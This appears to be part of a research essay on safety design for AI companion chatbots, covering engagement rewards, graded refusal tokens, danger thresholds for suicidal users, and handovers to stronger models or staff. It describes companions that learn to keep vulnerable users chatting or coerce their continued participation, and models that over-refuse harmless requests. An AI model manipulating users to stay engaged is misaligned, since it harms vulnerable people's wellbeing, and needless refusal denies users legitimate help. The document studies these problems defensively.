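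The bonus needn't be deliberate. People may rate a reply more highly if it ends by inviting them to say more, and training on those ratings would then favour such endings. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) offers a way to look for such a bonus from outside, by estimating what reward would explain AI companions' replies to vulnerable users. Its categories of reply include questions that prompt users to share more and reminders that the chatbot is always available.

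A developer could also penalise attempts to keep users in the chat. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trains a guard model to flag companions that use commands, threats or coercion to control a user's "continued participation in the interaction". Such a model would catch a companion that forbids someone to leave, but it would probably miss a gentle question at the end of every reply, which an engagement reward is more likely to produce.

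### Unrealistic simulated users

A chatbot trained on polite simulated users may behave badly with real ones. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% with UserLM-8b, whose messages were more varied and less complete. The researchers also tested whether simulators would slip into the assistant's role and answer their own question. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in 39% of cases.

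Simulated users are especially unrealistic about ending conversations, and a chatbot trained with one that almost never leaves can't learn that an unnecessary crisis message drives people away. UserLM-8b would be better at this, but it was trained on general ChatGPT conversations and may not accurately imitate how a suicidal person responds when asked about suicide. Slingshot AI's simulator, trained on real mental health sessions, would be more realistic.

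The developer has to choose the penalty for abandoning a user, and the trained policy will depend heavily on that number. Even a very realistic simulator can't determine it. The simulator can produce an angry message after a chat closes, but the simulated user has no life outside the chat that could get better or worse.

### Graded responses

The model needs more than one way to stop, and separate tokens like those of Jain and colleagues could provide this. One token could mean asking about risk, another avoiding a subject, another passing the conversation to a better model, and another closing the chat. Each token would have its own threshold, with lower thresholds for milder responses.

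The model needs separate scores for danger, forbidden requests and abuse, rather than a single scale with closing the chat at the top. Closing the chat may suit persistent abuse but not a growing danger of suicide, so a high danger score should block the token that closes it.

Suppose the thresholds on the danger score are 0.05 for asking and 0.30 for refusing to discuss methods. The woman scores 0.02 at turn 6, 0.15 at turn 7 and 0.40 at turn 8. The chatbot would carry on at turn 6, ask her directly at turn 7, and withhold the dose at turn 8 while continuing to talk. Chiu's three-round requirement would suit closing a chat on an abusive user, where waiting two more turns does little harm. For the question at turn 7, the same requirement would make the chatbot wait until turn 9 to ask.

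Training is harder when the model has more types of response to choose from. Ma and colleagues wanted to add a third option, redirecting the user safely, but their simple reward couldn't handle it because refusing and redirecting were both acceptable in harmful conversations, so they used another model as the judge. Their Qwen model then refused fewer harmless requests, 42.6% on XSB instead of 56.8%, but its safe replies fell from 93.4% to 87.6%. They introduced the judge and the third option together, so the result doesn't show what redirection alone would do.

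For passing a conversation to a better model, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold from the costs. It was designed for AI systems that work on tasks, but the reasoning carries over. Ignoring the cost of the remaining steps, the weaker model should hand over when its chance of success falls below

q − γ/L

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ the cost of the handover and L the cost of failure. If the stronger model handles 95% of such conversations well and a handover costs a twentieth as much as a failure, the weaker model should hand over when its own chance falls below 90%. The rule compares handing over now with never doing so, and leaves out the option of handing over at the next turn.

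A handover can do little good if it comes too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studied customer service at Alibaba, where staff could take over a chat themselves or wait for the software to pass it on. Customer ratings suffered much less when staff stepped in early than when the software escalated a chat that had already gone wrong. The staff may have picked chats that were easier to save, and unhappy shoppers are very different from people in crisis, but the result supports penalizing the model for every turn of delay.

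A developer who can't retrain a model can take a milder approach and give it a score for how delusional the user's latest message sounds. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of whether chatbots amplify delusional language, tested this approach, and the models' replies became more cautious and less likely to elaborate on the user's belief. The response can vary continuously with the score, so the tone doesn't change suddenly at a threshold. However, the score covers only the latest message, so it would miss signs spread over several turns.

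### Personal thresholds

Jain and colleagues designed refusal tokens partly for users who want different amounts of refusal. A developer could keep one trained model and store a few thresholds for each person. The researchers varied the thresholds over a whole test set, not for individual users, so personal thresholds are plausible but untested.

Users should be able to change the thresholds that reflect how much they can tolerate hearing about a subject, but not those that guard against danger. If the sleepless woman says she wants to hear less about her brother's illness, the app can lower the threshold for easing off that subject from, say, 0.5 to 0.3. If she later asks for the details, it can raise the threshold for that conversation. Neither request should change when the chatbot asks about suicide, since someone planning it has a reason to turn that question off.

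Keeping the two scores apart may be difficult. Jain and colleagues found that some requests fitted several of their categories, so suppressing one token didn't always prevent a refusal. Similarly, a message about wanting to be with a dead brother could count as grief or as a risk of suicide. If both scores came from a single token, a user's request for franker talk about death would also make the chatbot slower to detect that she was in danger.

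A system could also try to learn a threshold from behaviour by recording the score each time a user changed the subject or pressed "pause". But most people would provide only a handful of examples, some of which would reflect a bad evening or an interruption. A safer system would start with a default and give what the user says more weight than what it infers. It would also discard inferred changes after the conversation, because the user's tolerance may be different the next day.
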